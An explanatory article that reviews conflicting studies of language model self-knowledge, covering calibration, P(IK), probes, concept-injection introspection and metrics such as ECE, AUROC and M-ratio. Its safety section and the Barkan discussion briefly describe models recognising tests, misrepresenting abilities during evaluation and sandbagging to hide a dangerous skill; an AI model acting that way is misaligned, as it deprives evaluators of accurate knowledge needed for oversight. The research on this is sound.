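# Why studies of language model self-knowledge reach conflicting conclusions

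## What does it mean for a language model to know something about itself?

Language models are the AI systems that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In research on these models, self-knowledge means accurate information that a model has about what it knows, how it behaves or what is happening inside it. Researchers have tested models for self-knowledge since the early 2020s, with conflicting results. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review of the field by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes the findings on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge as "generally mixed".

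Two papers on this question have conflicting titles. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models, given questions in a suitable format, assign probabilities to their answers that match how often those answers are right. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger large language models (LLMs) on dated financial facts. OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the correct value for 76% of the facts that the researchers scored, but claimed to know the value for only 38% of the full set.

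The experiments contradict each other much less than the papers' titles do. Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with models that had no chat training, and measured confidence from the probabilities the models computed. Qian and colleagues gave chat models multiple-choice questions and counted how often each model picked an option containing the words "I know this value". A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

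### How a model produces text, and where researchers look

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It takes the text so far and computes a token probability, the probability that a given token comes next, for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this step can produce a whole essay. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

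That randomness makes it unclear what counts as knowing an answer. For part of their work, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and measured knowledge by the share that were right, so a model with 20 right answers counted as knowing the answer to a degree of two thirds. Owain Evans, an AI researcher whom they credit, pointed out that a model can score well on this measure by guessing. A model asked to name a composite integer (a whole number that is a product of smaller ones) between 1 and 100 can seem to know the answer to a degree of 75% by naming numbers at random. Qian and colleagues gave each model a single try at a multiple-choice question, where guessing would succeed about 27% of the time.

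A model turns text into probabilities in successive stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, and these lists are called hidden states or activations. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a model has no access to its own token probabilities, though it might have access to some internal signal that correlates with them. When a model writes "I am 90% sure", it produces the "90" the same way it produces any other token, so the number doesn't have to match the probability the model gave its answer.

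A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions. To make a usable assistant, developers train the base model further to follow instructions and chat, often by rewarding the responses that people prefer. This produces an instruction-tuned model. Kadavath and colleagues note that the extra training tends to shift token probabilities towards whatever behaviour earned the most reward, which can make an instruction-tuned model's probabilities look far too extreme. A finding about one kind of model may therefore not hold for the other, even when the two share nearly all their training.

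Elicitation is the method researchers use to get a judgement out of a model. They can ask it a question and take the reply at face value, or they can show it a proposed answer, offer the options "True" and "False", and read the token probability of "True", regardless of what the model would have written. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compares asking models about grammar with reading their probabilities. The researchers took pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and multiplied the token probabilities in each sentence to see which one a model gave the higher probability. They also asked the models directly, with prompts such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" All 21 models beat chance by both methods, but the two methods agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale (Cohen's kappa)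 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A researcher's conclusions about what one of these models "knows" about grammar would therefore depend on the method.

Researchers can also ignore the model's output and examine its hidden states with a probe, which is a small classifier. They record the hidden states for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, train the classifier to tell the two groups apart from the hidden states alone, and test it on answers it has not seen. Azaria and Mitchell titled their 2023 paper in this line of work *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true.

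A probe's success also may not mean that the model itself knows something. A probe can pick up a signal that has no effect on anything the model writes, just as a blood test can pick up an illness that the patient has not noticed. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about an experiment in which a probe improved a model's decisions about when to use outside tools. The improvement relied on an outside intervention and not on the model's own judgement.

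Almost every test of whether a model knows its own limits needs a grader, a rule, person or model that marks the answers right or wrong. For trivia questions, Kadavath and colleagues used a string comparison, in which a program checks the model's text against a reference answer. A strict comparison can mark "George Washington, the first US president" wrong because the reference reads "George Washington". The grader's mistake then makes the model look overconfident.

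### Answers, behaviour and internal states

Studies of self-knowledge differ most basically in what the model is supposed to know about. One possibility is whether its answer is right. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) gives the example of an assistant with web search that receives two questions. One asks for the name of the treaty that governs international sales of conventional weapons. The other asks which precious metal's price in New Delhi dropped by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams on 18 November 2025. The assistant should answer the first question from memory and look up the second, so it has to judge, before answering, which one it can get right without searching.

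Kadavath and colleagues point out that whether "George Washington" is the correct answer is a fact about the world, even if the model proposed it. A model's ability to answer a question, by contrast, is a fact about that model, since different models know different things. But a model might predict its own ability well by estimating how hard the question is for anyone, so good predictions alone do not show that it has drawn on anything specific to itself.

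A model might also know how it would behave in a given situation. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about properties of answers they had not yet given. In one example, the model completes "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd". When the researchers ask in a separate conversation what the second character of its output would be, the correct reply is "i". The reply only has to match what the model actually does, even if the completion is historically inaccurate. This kind of knowledge can also concern broader tendencies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites models that, after training on examples of insecure code, could state "The code I write is insecure" although nobody had trained them to describe themselves.

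Self-knowledge can also concern what is going on inside the model now. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used concept injection, which means adding the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's hidden states and asking whether it notices anything. In one trial, the pattern came from text in capital letters, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. Lindsey leaves open whether this involves subjective experience, which the definition of self-knowledge doesn't require.

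In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such reports show a model monitoring its own states, because the open models they tested often confused an injection with a prompt that pushed them towards a concept. They raise a related doubt about Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who had models predict labels computed from the models' own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the input could predict the labels as well.

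A positive result about a model's knowledge of its answers, behaviour or internal states does not imply a positive result for the other two. Researchers check claims about answers against a reference answer, claims about behaviour against the model's later output, and claims about internal states against a change they made to its activations. A model could correctly predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia and still rate that wrong answer as certainly true. It could also judge accurately which questions it gets right, yet fail to detect a concept that someone has just added to its hidden states.

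The limited evidence mostly fits this separation. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that the training did not make them better at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. Lindsey found that even abilities concerning internal states can depend on different layers of Claude Opus 4.1, as with noticing an injected concept and noticing that someone else wrote part of its response. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, scored 18 models on 15 separate abilities, including confidence in answers and recognition of the model's own writing, and found that these had developed unevenly. There is also a hint that some abilities share a mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work in which models could still describe their trained behaviour when the training had changed only a single added vector, and suggests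 that the mechanism may be related to the one that detects injected concepts. Even if this holds up, each ability would still need to be tested separately.

Researchers also disagree about how strict to be about any of these. A model that correctly calls itself a language model may only be repeating its training data, so researchers often reserve the word "introspection" for something stricter than accuracy. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), who studied whether a model can infer its own temperature setting, require a causal connection between the internal state and the report, according to *Don't Ask* (2026). *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) recounts that Song and co-authors replied in a second 2025 paper that a causal connection is not enough. They require privileged access, meaning that the model has access to facts about itself that an outside observer with the same resources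 lacks. Two teams could therefore agree on an experiment's results and still disagree about whether the model introspected.

### Why it matters for AI safety

Developers would like to ask a model what it cannot do, or what it is inclined to do, and rely on the reply. Binder and colleagues suggest that asking a model about its beliefs and goals could replace painstaking analysis of its internals. Some users already rely on such replies. Analysts test how well a model forecasts markets by running it on past dates, but the test is worthless if the model learned the outcomes in training. According to Qian and colleagues, one safeguard in use is to ask the model where its knowledge ends. GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly guessed 55.51 from four candidates. An analyst who trusted the denial would have counted that guess as a forecast. The same gap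 between what a model can do and what it claims would be a safety problem if the question concerned a dangerous skill.

Accurate self-knowledge also carries a risk. Binder and colleagues warn that a model might work out from the scope of its own knowledge how its developers are evaluating it, and use this to get around human oversight. Liu and colleagues add that a dishonest model could misrepresent its abilities during an evaluation, and Lindsey mentions deception as a more speculative concern. None of the self-knowledge experiments above shows a model doing this. But if a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its developers learn little about how it will behave afterwards, and models seem comparatively good at recognising tests. When Li and colleagues compared models with people, the median model did better on only one ability, judging what stage it is in, such as evaluation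 or deployment.

The table pairs claims that models have some form of self-knowledge with claims that they lack it or that the evidence falls short.

| Claim in favour | Claim against |
|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues: large models can judge which of their answers are right | Qian and colleagues: models' claims to know do not reliably separate known facts from unknown ones |
| Azaria and Mitchell: a model's internal state shows when it is producing a falsehood | Cheang and colleagues: internal states mainly reflect recall, not truth |
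| Binder and colleagues: a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour | Song and colleagues: a model's answers about language show no special access to its own probabilities |
| Lindsey: models can sometimes notice and name an injected concept | Singh and colleagues: models cannot reliably tell an injection from a manipulated prompt |
| Ji-An and colleagues: models can report on their own hidden states | Singh and colleagues: classifiers that see only the input do as well |
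| Comsa and Shanahan: a report is introspective if the internal state causes it | Song and co-authors, second 2025 paper: introspection requires privileged access |

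## Do models know which questions they can answer?

Two papers with nearly the same title tested different abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models recognise questions that nobody can answer, such as whether humans will ever discover alien life. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model recognises which ordinary trivia questions it gets wrong. A model can recognise unanswerable questions without any information about itself, but to recognise the trivia questions it gets wrong, it has to know something about its own memory, or at least about which questions similar models tend to get wrong.

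Other researchers have asked models to grade their own answers, predict whether they would succeed at a programming task, recite everything they had learned about a person, or say which dated facts they know. Most of their papers cite Kadavath et al. (2022) as a starting point.

### Judging an answer and judging a question

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, meaning that options they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. But a model can do this by comparing the options with each other, without judging whether any of them is right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, even for the largest model. So they switched to having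 the model judge one answer at a time.

P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to one of its own answers being true. The researchers sampled an answer from the model, showed it that answer, and measured the probability it gave to the token "True". In a variant, the prompt also listed five answers sampled from the model. For a question about the third president of the United States, the list was James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson, George Washington, and the model had to judge whether "James Monroe" was true. The repeated Jefferson is a useful clue, because a model tends to repeat an answer it knows.

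The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, school maths problems and Python programming. Larger models did better in almost all cases. The answers that the 52-billion-parameter model gave more than a 50% chance of being right were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

Without solved examples from the same task in the prompt, P(True) was mostly near 50% and poorly calibrated, although in the largest model it still separated right answers from wrong ones. Twenty solved examples made it reasonably well calibrated. Writing those examples requires knowing the correct answers, so the good calibration applies to a model that has already seen similar answers marked. Listing five answers helped with short answers but much less with long solutions. Models of every size were also better at marking answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that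 a model's own answers may lie close to the border of what it rates as believable, which would make its own mistakes hard to catch.

Their other measure, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", predicts whether the model will get a question right before it answers. The models needed further training to make this prediction, so the researchers added a small output that turns the model's processing of the question into a single probability. If the model answered a trivia question correctly in 20 of 30 attempts, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The researchers then retrained the whole model to predict these labels.

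On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated. Its AUROC was 0.864, which is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. Guessing would give 0.5. A question counted as one the model can answer if more than half of the 30 answers were right. The researchers then tested the same predictor on other kinds of task and compared it with a version trained on every task except the school maths problems.

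| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on all tasks except school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictor trained on trivia did little better than guessing on the story task, where it gave low scores to everything. It did better on arithmetic, but those problems ranged from "4 plus 9" to "622 * 363 - 596", so it was easy to see which ones a small model was more likely to get wrong. On the other tasks the trivia-trained predictor was mostly underconfident. Training on a broader set of questions made it overconfident on the school maths problems, which neither version had trained on. A trained P(IK) is therefore good evidence about questions like those in its training data and much weaker evidence about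 anything else.

P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%, although the researchers had trained the predictor only on questions without accompanying text.

It is harder to say whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or how hard the question is for any model. To find out, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and different training data. Model A answered 650 trivia questions that model B got wrong, and B answered 826 that A got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions that only it could answer and 40.8% on those that only B could. Model B's averages were 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on A's. Each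 model gave higher predictions for the questions that only it could answer, but by only about six percentage points. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted A's successes as well as A did (0.863 in both cases), while A was slightly worse than B at predicting B's (0.846 against 0.872). P(IK) seems to have mostly measured general difficulty, with a small part specific to the model. The two models had also trained on some of the same text and got many of the same questions right, which limited how large a difference the experiment could show.

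### Questions that nobody can answer

Yin and colleagues wanted to test models without training them first. They collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts, working separately, all judged unanswerable. To these they added 2,337 answerable questions on similar subjects, and they called the whole set SelfAware. Sorting a sample of 100 unanswerable questions by hand gave five categories:

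- completely subjective (27%), such as whether you would rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea
- no scientific consensus (25%), such as whether we are alone in the universe
- philosophical (23%), such as how god came from nothingness
- imagination (15%), such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050
- too many variables (10%), mostly underspecified sums

A model is marked correct on these questions if its reply expresses uncertainty. To detect this automatically, the researchers compiled a list of sentences that express uncertainty and filtered it by hand. A program split each reply into short pieces and scored how similar each piece was in meaning to the listed sentences. A reply counted as uncertain if a piece scored above 0.75. All the listed sentences came from OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, so this method could miss uncertainty that another model phrased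 differently.

Some of the questions labeled unanswerable also seem answerable. In one, John has earned 6 dollars and 18 dollars, spends "3 or 5" dollars a week, and wants to know how long the money will last. "Eight weeks at 3 dollars, or nearly five at 5 dollars" seems a good answer, but a model that gave it would be marked wrong.

The researchers tested 20 models and scored them by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model flags with the share of its flags that are right. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored highest of the models, at 75.47%, while people scored 84.93%. A model that expressed doubt about every question in SelfAware would score about 47%, only about 38 points below people. The human figure is the average of two volunteers, who had half an hour for 100 questions, and GPT-4 was also tested on only 100. With samples that small, the nine-point gap is weak evidence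 about people and models in general.

A bigger problem is that the test counts questions as answerable even when the model may not know the answer. Yin and colleagues reasoned that models probably knew the answers to the other 2,337 questions because the answers were in Wikipedia, which the models had trained on. Yet GPT-4 got only 42.64% of the answerable questions right. If it had honestly said that it didn't know the answer to one of the rest, the test would have counted that as a false alarm and lowered its score.

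An invented example shows how far the two kinds of knowledge can come apart. Suppose that a model faces 200 questions, of which 100 are unanswerable by anyone. If it tried the other 100, it would get 60 right and 40 wrong. This is what it does:

| Questions | Refuses | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that nobody can answer | 90 | 10 |
| 60 that it would get right | 5 | 55 |
| 40 that it would get wrong | 0 | 40 |

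The model sorts 185 of the 200 questions correctly by answerability (90 refusals and 95 attempts), or 92.5%. Its F1 would be about 92%, well above the human score on SelfAware. But it refused none of the 40 answerable questions it got wrong, and the only answerable questions it did refuse were ones it would have got right. A user who asks it answerable questions would be better off if it never refused. A second model with the same knowledge could refuse exactly the 40 answerable questions it would get wrong and attempt all the unanswerable ones. Its refusals would match the limits of its memory perfectly, but it would sort only 30% of the questions correctly by answerability.

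SelfAware is still useful, because people do ask unanswerable questions, and an assistant that confidently names the fastest transport of 2050 has a real fault. But a high score is evidence only that a model recognises unanswerable questions, not that it recognises gaps in its own knowledge.

The results from 2022 and 2023 describe models that have since been replaced many times, and not every study has found the same gap between people and models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports a 2025 study by Cash and colleagues in which models judged their chances on trivia and on interpreting drawings about as accurately as people did, or more accurately. But that study tested forecasts of one's own success, so it doesn't show how newer models would do on SelfAware.

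### Questions that one model cannot answer

Cheng and colleagues tested one model, Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and counted the question as known only if all ten were right. Of 11,313 test questions, 45% met this standard. They then told the model to reply "I don't know" whenever it didn't know the answer. It refused to answer about 54% of the questions that hadn't met the standard. On a second set of questions, taken from real Google searches, the figure was about 55%.

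They also gave the model 8,857 questions about entities that other researchers had made up, so no model could have learned the answers. With the same instruction, it refused 92% of them. Llama-2-7b-chat therefore shows a less stark version of the split in the invented example. It was good at recognizing made-up entities but missed almost half of the gaps in its ordinary knowledge.

Part of that shortfall comes from the strict definition of a known question. A question that the model got right nine times out of ten counted as unknown, so some of the answers it gave when it was expected to refuse were probably correct. The researchers found that changing the threshold changed which questions counted as known and how readily a model trained on those labels refused.

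They then trained the model on its own list of known and unknown questions. This raised the share of questions it correctly answered or rightly refused from 67% to as much as 79%, depending on the training method. Lists made for other models worked less well. With one training method, Llama-2-7b-chat reached 75% using its own list, 69% using one made for Mistral and 62% using one made for Baichuan. But the other two lists also contained more unknown questions and made the model refuse more often, which could explain much of the difference. The gap is therefore not strong evidence that the model learned to consult its own memory.

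Li and colleagues applied a model-specific definition in AwarenessBench, using very hard questions from GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered a question and then said "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it knew how to solve it. The model scored a point for a right answer followed by "Yes" or a wrong answer followed by "No".

A model that gets 20% of the questions right can score 80% on this measure by saying "No" every time. A high score might therefore mean that a model can tell which questions it can answer, or only that it gets most questions wrong and usually says "No". To tell which, we also need its accuracy and its rate of "Yes" answers. A model can also know how to solve a problem and still get it wrong, for example by choosing the right method but making an arithmetic mistake.

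The comparison with people is also a poor guide to how models and people compare at judging the limits of their knowledge. The weakest of three human groups beat the median model by 50.6% on what Li and colleagues call self-awareness, the category that includes this test. But Li and colleagues left two of the category's four abilities out of the human test and, after a pilot, set people's score on a third, recognising one's own writing, at 100%.

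### Forecasting success at a task

In the AwarenessBench test, the model can see its own attempt when it judges. Barkan and colleagues instead studied forecasts made before any attempt, because an AI system that acts in the world has to decide whether to start a task. They showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked for the chance of success as a percentage, a form of verbalised confidence (confidence that a model states in its answer). The prompt warned that failure after a confident forecast would have very serious consequences. The researchers then had each model attempt the tasks separately.

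Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found that self-evaluation improves with size, but they compared base models from a single family and used the models' probabilities, so the two results can both be true. Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning for these tasks, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast.

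In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. It earned a dollar for each correct program and lost a dollar for each faulty one, and the researchers chose the jobs so that it would succeed at half of them. It saw the result of each job it accepted before the next offer arrived. No model's average forecast of its chance of success fell to 50%, however many failures it had seen. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still became choosier, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half the jobs and making a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting about as many as before, and its profit stayed near zero. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, so they lost profit because the forecasts were too high.

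The researchers' choice of jobs limits what this result can show about self-knowledge. They drew the jobs from 271 tasks that every model solved and 193 that every model failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. A model could therefore pick the right jobs by judging how hard a task is for language models in general. The same doubt applies to P(IK), and this design cannot resolve it.

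The third experiment used 499 longer tasks, in which a model fixes a fault in real software over as many as 70 steps and makes a new forecast after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four models were clearly better at telling success from failure after submitting their work than after the first step. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it.

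Barkan and colleagues find these results somewhat reassuring. A model that wanted to hide a dangerous skill by aiming for a chosen low score would need to know which questions it can get right. An overconfident model would score below its target, perhaps by enough for evaluators to notice. The results cover models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and the researchers warn that calibration could improve rapidly.

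### How much a model knows, and up to what date

In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) used invented diaries to test whether models know how many facts they have learned about a person. Each fictional diarist wrote one to eight short entries, and the researchers trained models on each entry as a separate document. For 90% of the diarists, they also trained the models on a request such as "Recall all of Tom's diary entries, in order", with the correct answer. They then tested the models on the remaining diarists, whose entries the models had seen without the request. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, without errors, and nothing more.

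With 32,000 diarists, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta's OPT family got 92% of the answers right, while the smallest Pythia model got 22% and the smallest Flan-T5 model 13%. Models that were too small or had trained on too few diaries recalled a seemingly random number of entries. Larger models tended to recall the right number. Prato and colleagues conclude that, given enough scale, all the model families know how much they know about a topic.

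That may be too strong. The researchers asked the models to recite a diarist's entries, not to say how many there were. A model could do this without knowing the total, by remembering which entry follows which and which one is last. The models did continue from the third entry to the fourth when the researchers started them partway through. The models also had at most 3 billion parameters and trained so heavily on the diaries that they may have lost other abilities, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot's knowledge of a real person.

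A model's knowledge also has an end date, because its training data do. Qian and colleagues tested models on 2,226 financial facts dated from 1999 to 2026. For each model, they compared the quarter when its accuracy dropped most of the way to guessing with the quarter when it stopped claiming to know the values. For GPT-5, both were the third quarter of 2024, which matches the cutoff that OpenAI states. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had lost most of its accuracy after the second quarter of 2021 but kept claiming to know the values until early 2023. These dates depend on the threshold the researchers chose. With a different one, the gap for GPT-4o grew from one quarter to six, while the gap for Llama-3.3-70B stayed at six or seven.

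Asking a model for its cutoff date is no more reliable. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench*, a public benchmark with more than 1,700 questions about the years 2021 to 2025, shows that the dates models give often differ from the measured cutoffs by months or even years. The dates developers publish often differ by as much.

GPT-5 was right about when its knowledge ends but unreliable about which facts it knew. It denied knowing every scored fact from after its cutoff and got 33% of them right, close to chance. But it also denied knowing 46% of the facts from before the cutoff, and got 75% of those right. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was largest for share prices, where it picked the right value 59% of the time but claimed to know it 5% of the time. Two small Qwen models made the opposite error, claiming to know about 70% of the facts but getting little more than a third right.

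Both models were, however, right more often about facts they claimed to know than about facts they said they didn't. GPT-5 was right about 95% of the first group and 61% of the second, and GPT-4o about 83% and 34%. GPT-5 seems to claim knowledge only when it is nearly certain. The test also let the models choose from a few values, so a rough memory of a share price could be enough to pick the right one. Cheng and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model produced it correctly ten times out of ten. By that standard, GPT-5 might have been correct to deny knowing some of the facts it got right.

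## Can the choice of metric reverse the verdict?

GPT-5's claims to know financial facts look bad or fairly good depending on the metric. They greatly understated how much the model knew, but they helped distinguish the facts it knew from those it didn't.

Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is different from calibration. A model can have either without the other, so two teams could test the same model on the same questions, choose different metrics and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

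### Three common metrics

For each question a model answers, let c be its confidence in the answer, from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, counting each bin in proportion to the answers in it:

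ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |share right − average c|

An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = average of (c − y)²

The Brier score averages the squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence contributes 0.81 to the average, and a right one contributes 0.01. The score depends on calibration, discrimination and how many answers the model gets right, so it measures how good the probabilities are overall but doesn't show which of the three explains the result.

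The AUROC, used above to score P(IK), measures discrimination. It compares a random right answer with a random wrong one and counts ties as half:

AUROC = P(c of right > c of wrong) + ½ × P(c of right = c of wrong)

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses AUROC as its main metric because that metric shows whether a system could pick a confidence cut-off and pass everything below it to someone else.

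### Two models that swap places

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes two imaginary models. Model A assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and assigns 95% confidence to its right answers and 60% to its wrong ones.

All of model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.9, so its ECE is 0. Model B's answers fall into two bins. The 95% bin holds 80% of the answers, all of them right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05. The 60% bin holds the other 20%, all of them wrong, so the gap is 0.60. Model B's ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16.

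Model A gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1.0. Model A's Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and model B's is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.074.

A third model shows that the Brier score doesn't always agree with AUROC. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) imagine someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. Model C in the table follows this pattern and has the same accuracy as model B.

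| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Confidence when right | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Confidence when wrong | 90% | 60% | 99% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.198 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.074 | 0.196 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Cacioli concludes that ECE ranks the wrong model higher, because only model B's confidence shows which answers to trust. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, makes the same point with a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling which days are more likely to be rainy.

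I think model B is better if the user can choose which answers to check. They could accept everything marked 95%, look up everything marked 60% and end up with no errors. A developer who had graded some of model B's answers could also fix its calibration by relabelling 95% as 100% and 60% as 0%, but no relabelling would help model A. If the user has to accept every answer, though, model A is better because it is right more often.

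Model C would mislead anyone who took "99%" at face value, and real models can behave similarly. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.884 for the confidence attached to claims in biographies, but the false claims still had an average confidence of 83%. These numbers are rough because only five claims were false.

ECE also depends on the bins. Model B's average confidence is 88% and its accuracy is 80%, so putting all its answers in one bin would lower its ECE from 0.16 to 0.08. Its slight underconfidence about right answers would cancel part of its overconfidence about wrong ones.

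The choice of metric can also reverse the ranking of real models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct was better calibrated than Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, with a lower ECE (0.089 against 0.112). Mistral scored higher on d_a, a measure of discrimination (1.97 against 1.39), but Llama scored higher on AUROC, which also measures discrimination (0.773 against 0.713). Cacioli's later study reused these answers and at first reported the opposite order for AUROC, with 0.831 for Llama and 0.855 for Mistral. The two studies binned the confidence scores differently, which may explain the change, although Cacioli had found AUROC robust to the choice of bins. All these figures relied on an automated grader that later proved faulty.

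### Why accuracy moves the score

Models A and B also differ in accuracy, which makes them harder to compare than the example suggests. Psychologists who study metacognition, people's ability to judge their own thinking, have used signal detection theory for decades to deal with this problem.

The theory describes a choice between two options, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each sentence produces some internal evidence. Positive sentences produce more on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the chooser makes mistakes. The quantity d' (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

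d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the chooser calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. d' is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d' is about 2.

Now suppose that the chooser bases its confidence on all the same evidence. With a d' of 1, it is right 69% of the time, and the theory predicts an AUROC of about 0.66. With a d' of 2, it is right 84% of the time, and the predicted AUROC is about 0.80. The chooser is equally good at judging its own answers in both cases. Its AUROC is higher in the second because the task is easier or the evidence is sharper, so anyone who compared the AUROCs would wrongly credit it with more self-knowledge.

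Meta-d' is meant to correct for this. It is the d' that an ideal chooser would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that researchers actually observed. Dividing it by the real d' gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d' / d'

Both choosers in the example have an M-ratio of 1, which means that their confidence reflected all the evidence available for the choice.

Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each choice they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model completed 20,000 trials on the first task and 10,000 on each of the others.

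M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so every model used much, but not all, of its evidence. GPT-5's M-ratio was about the same on all three tasks, while its AUROC changed along with d' from task to task. Across the nine model-task combinations, AUROC and d' had a rank correlation of 0.9, where 1 means identical order.

Mistral-Medium had a higher M-ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences, but a lower AUROC, so the ranking depends on the metric. Servajean and Servajean picked this pair to illustrate the problem, and the two results differ in both model and task. When they compared different models on the same task, AUROC and M-ratio mostly agreed. AUROC therefore seems reasonable for comparing models of similar ability on one task, but poor for comparing one model's self-knowledge across tasks of different difficulty.

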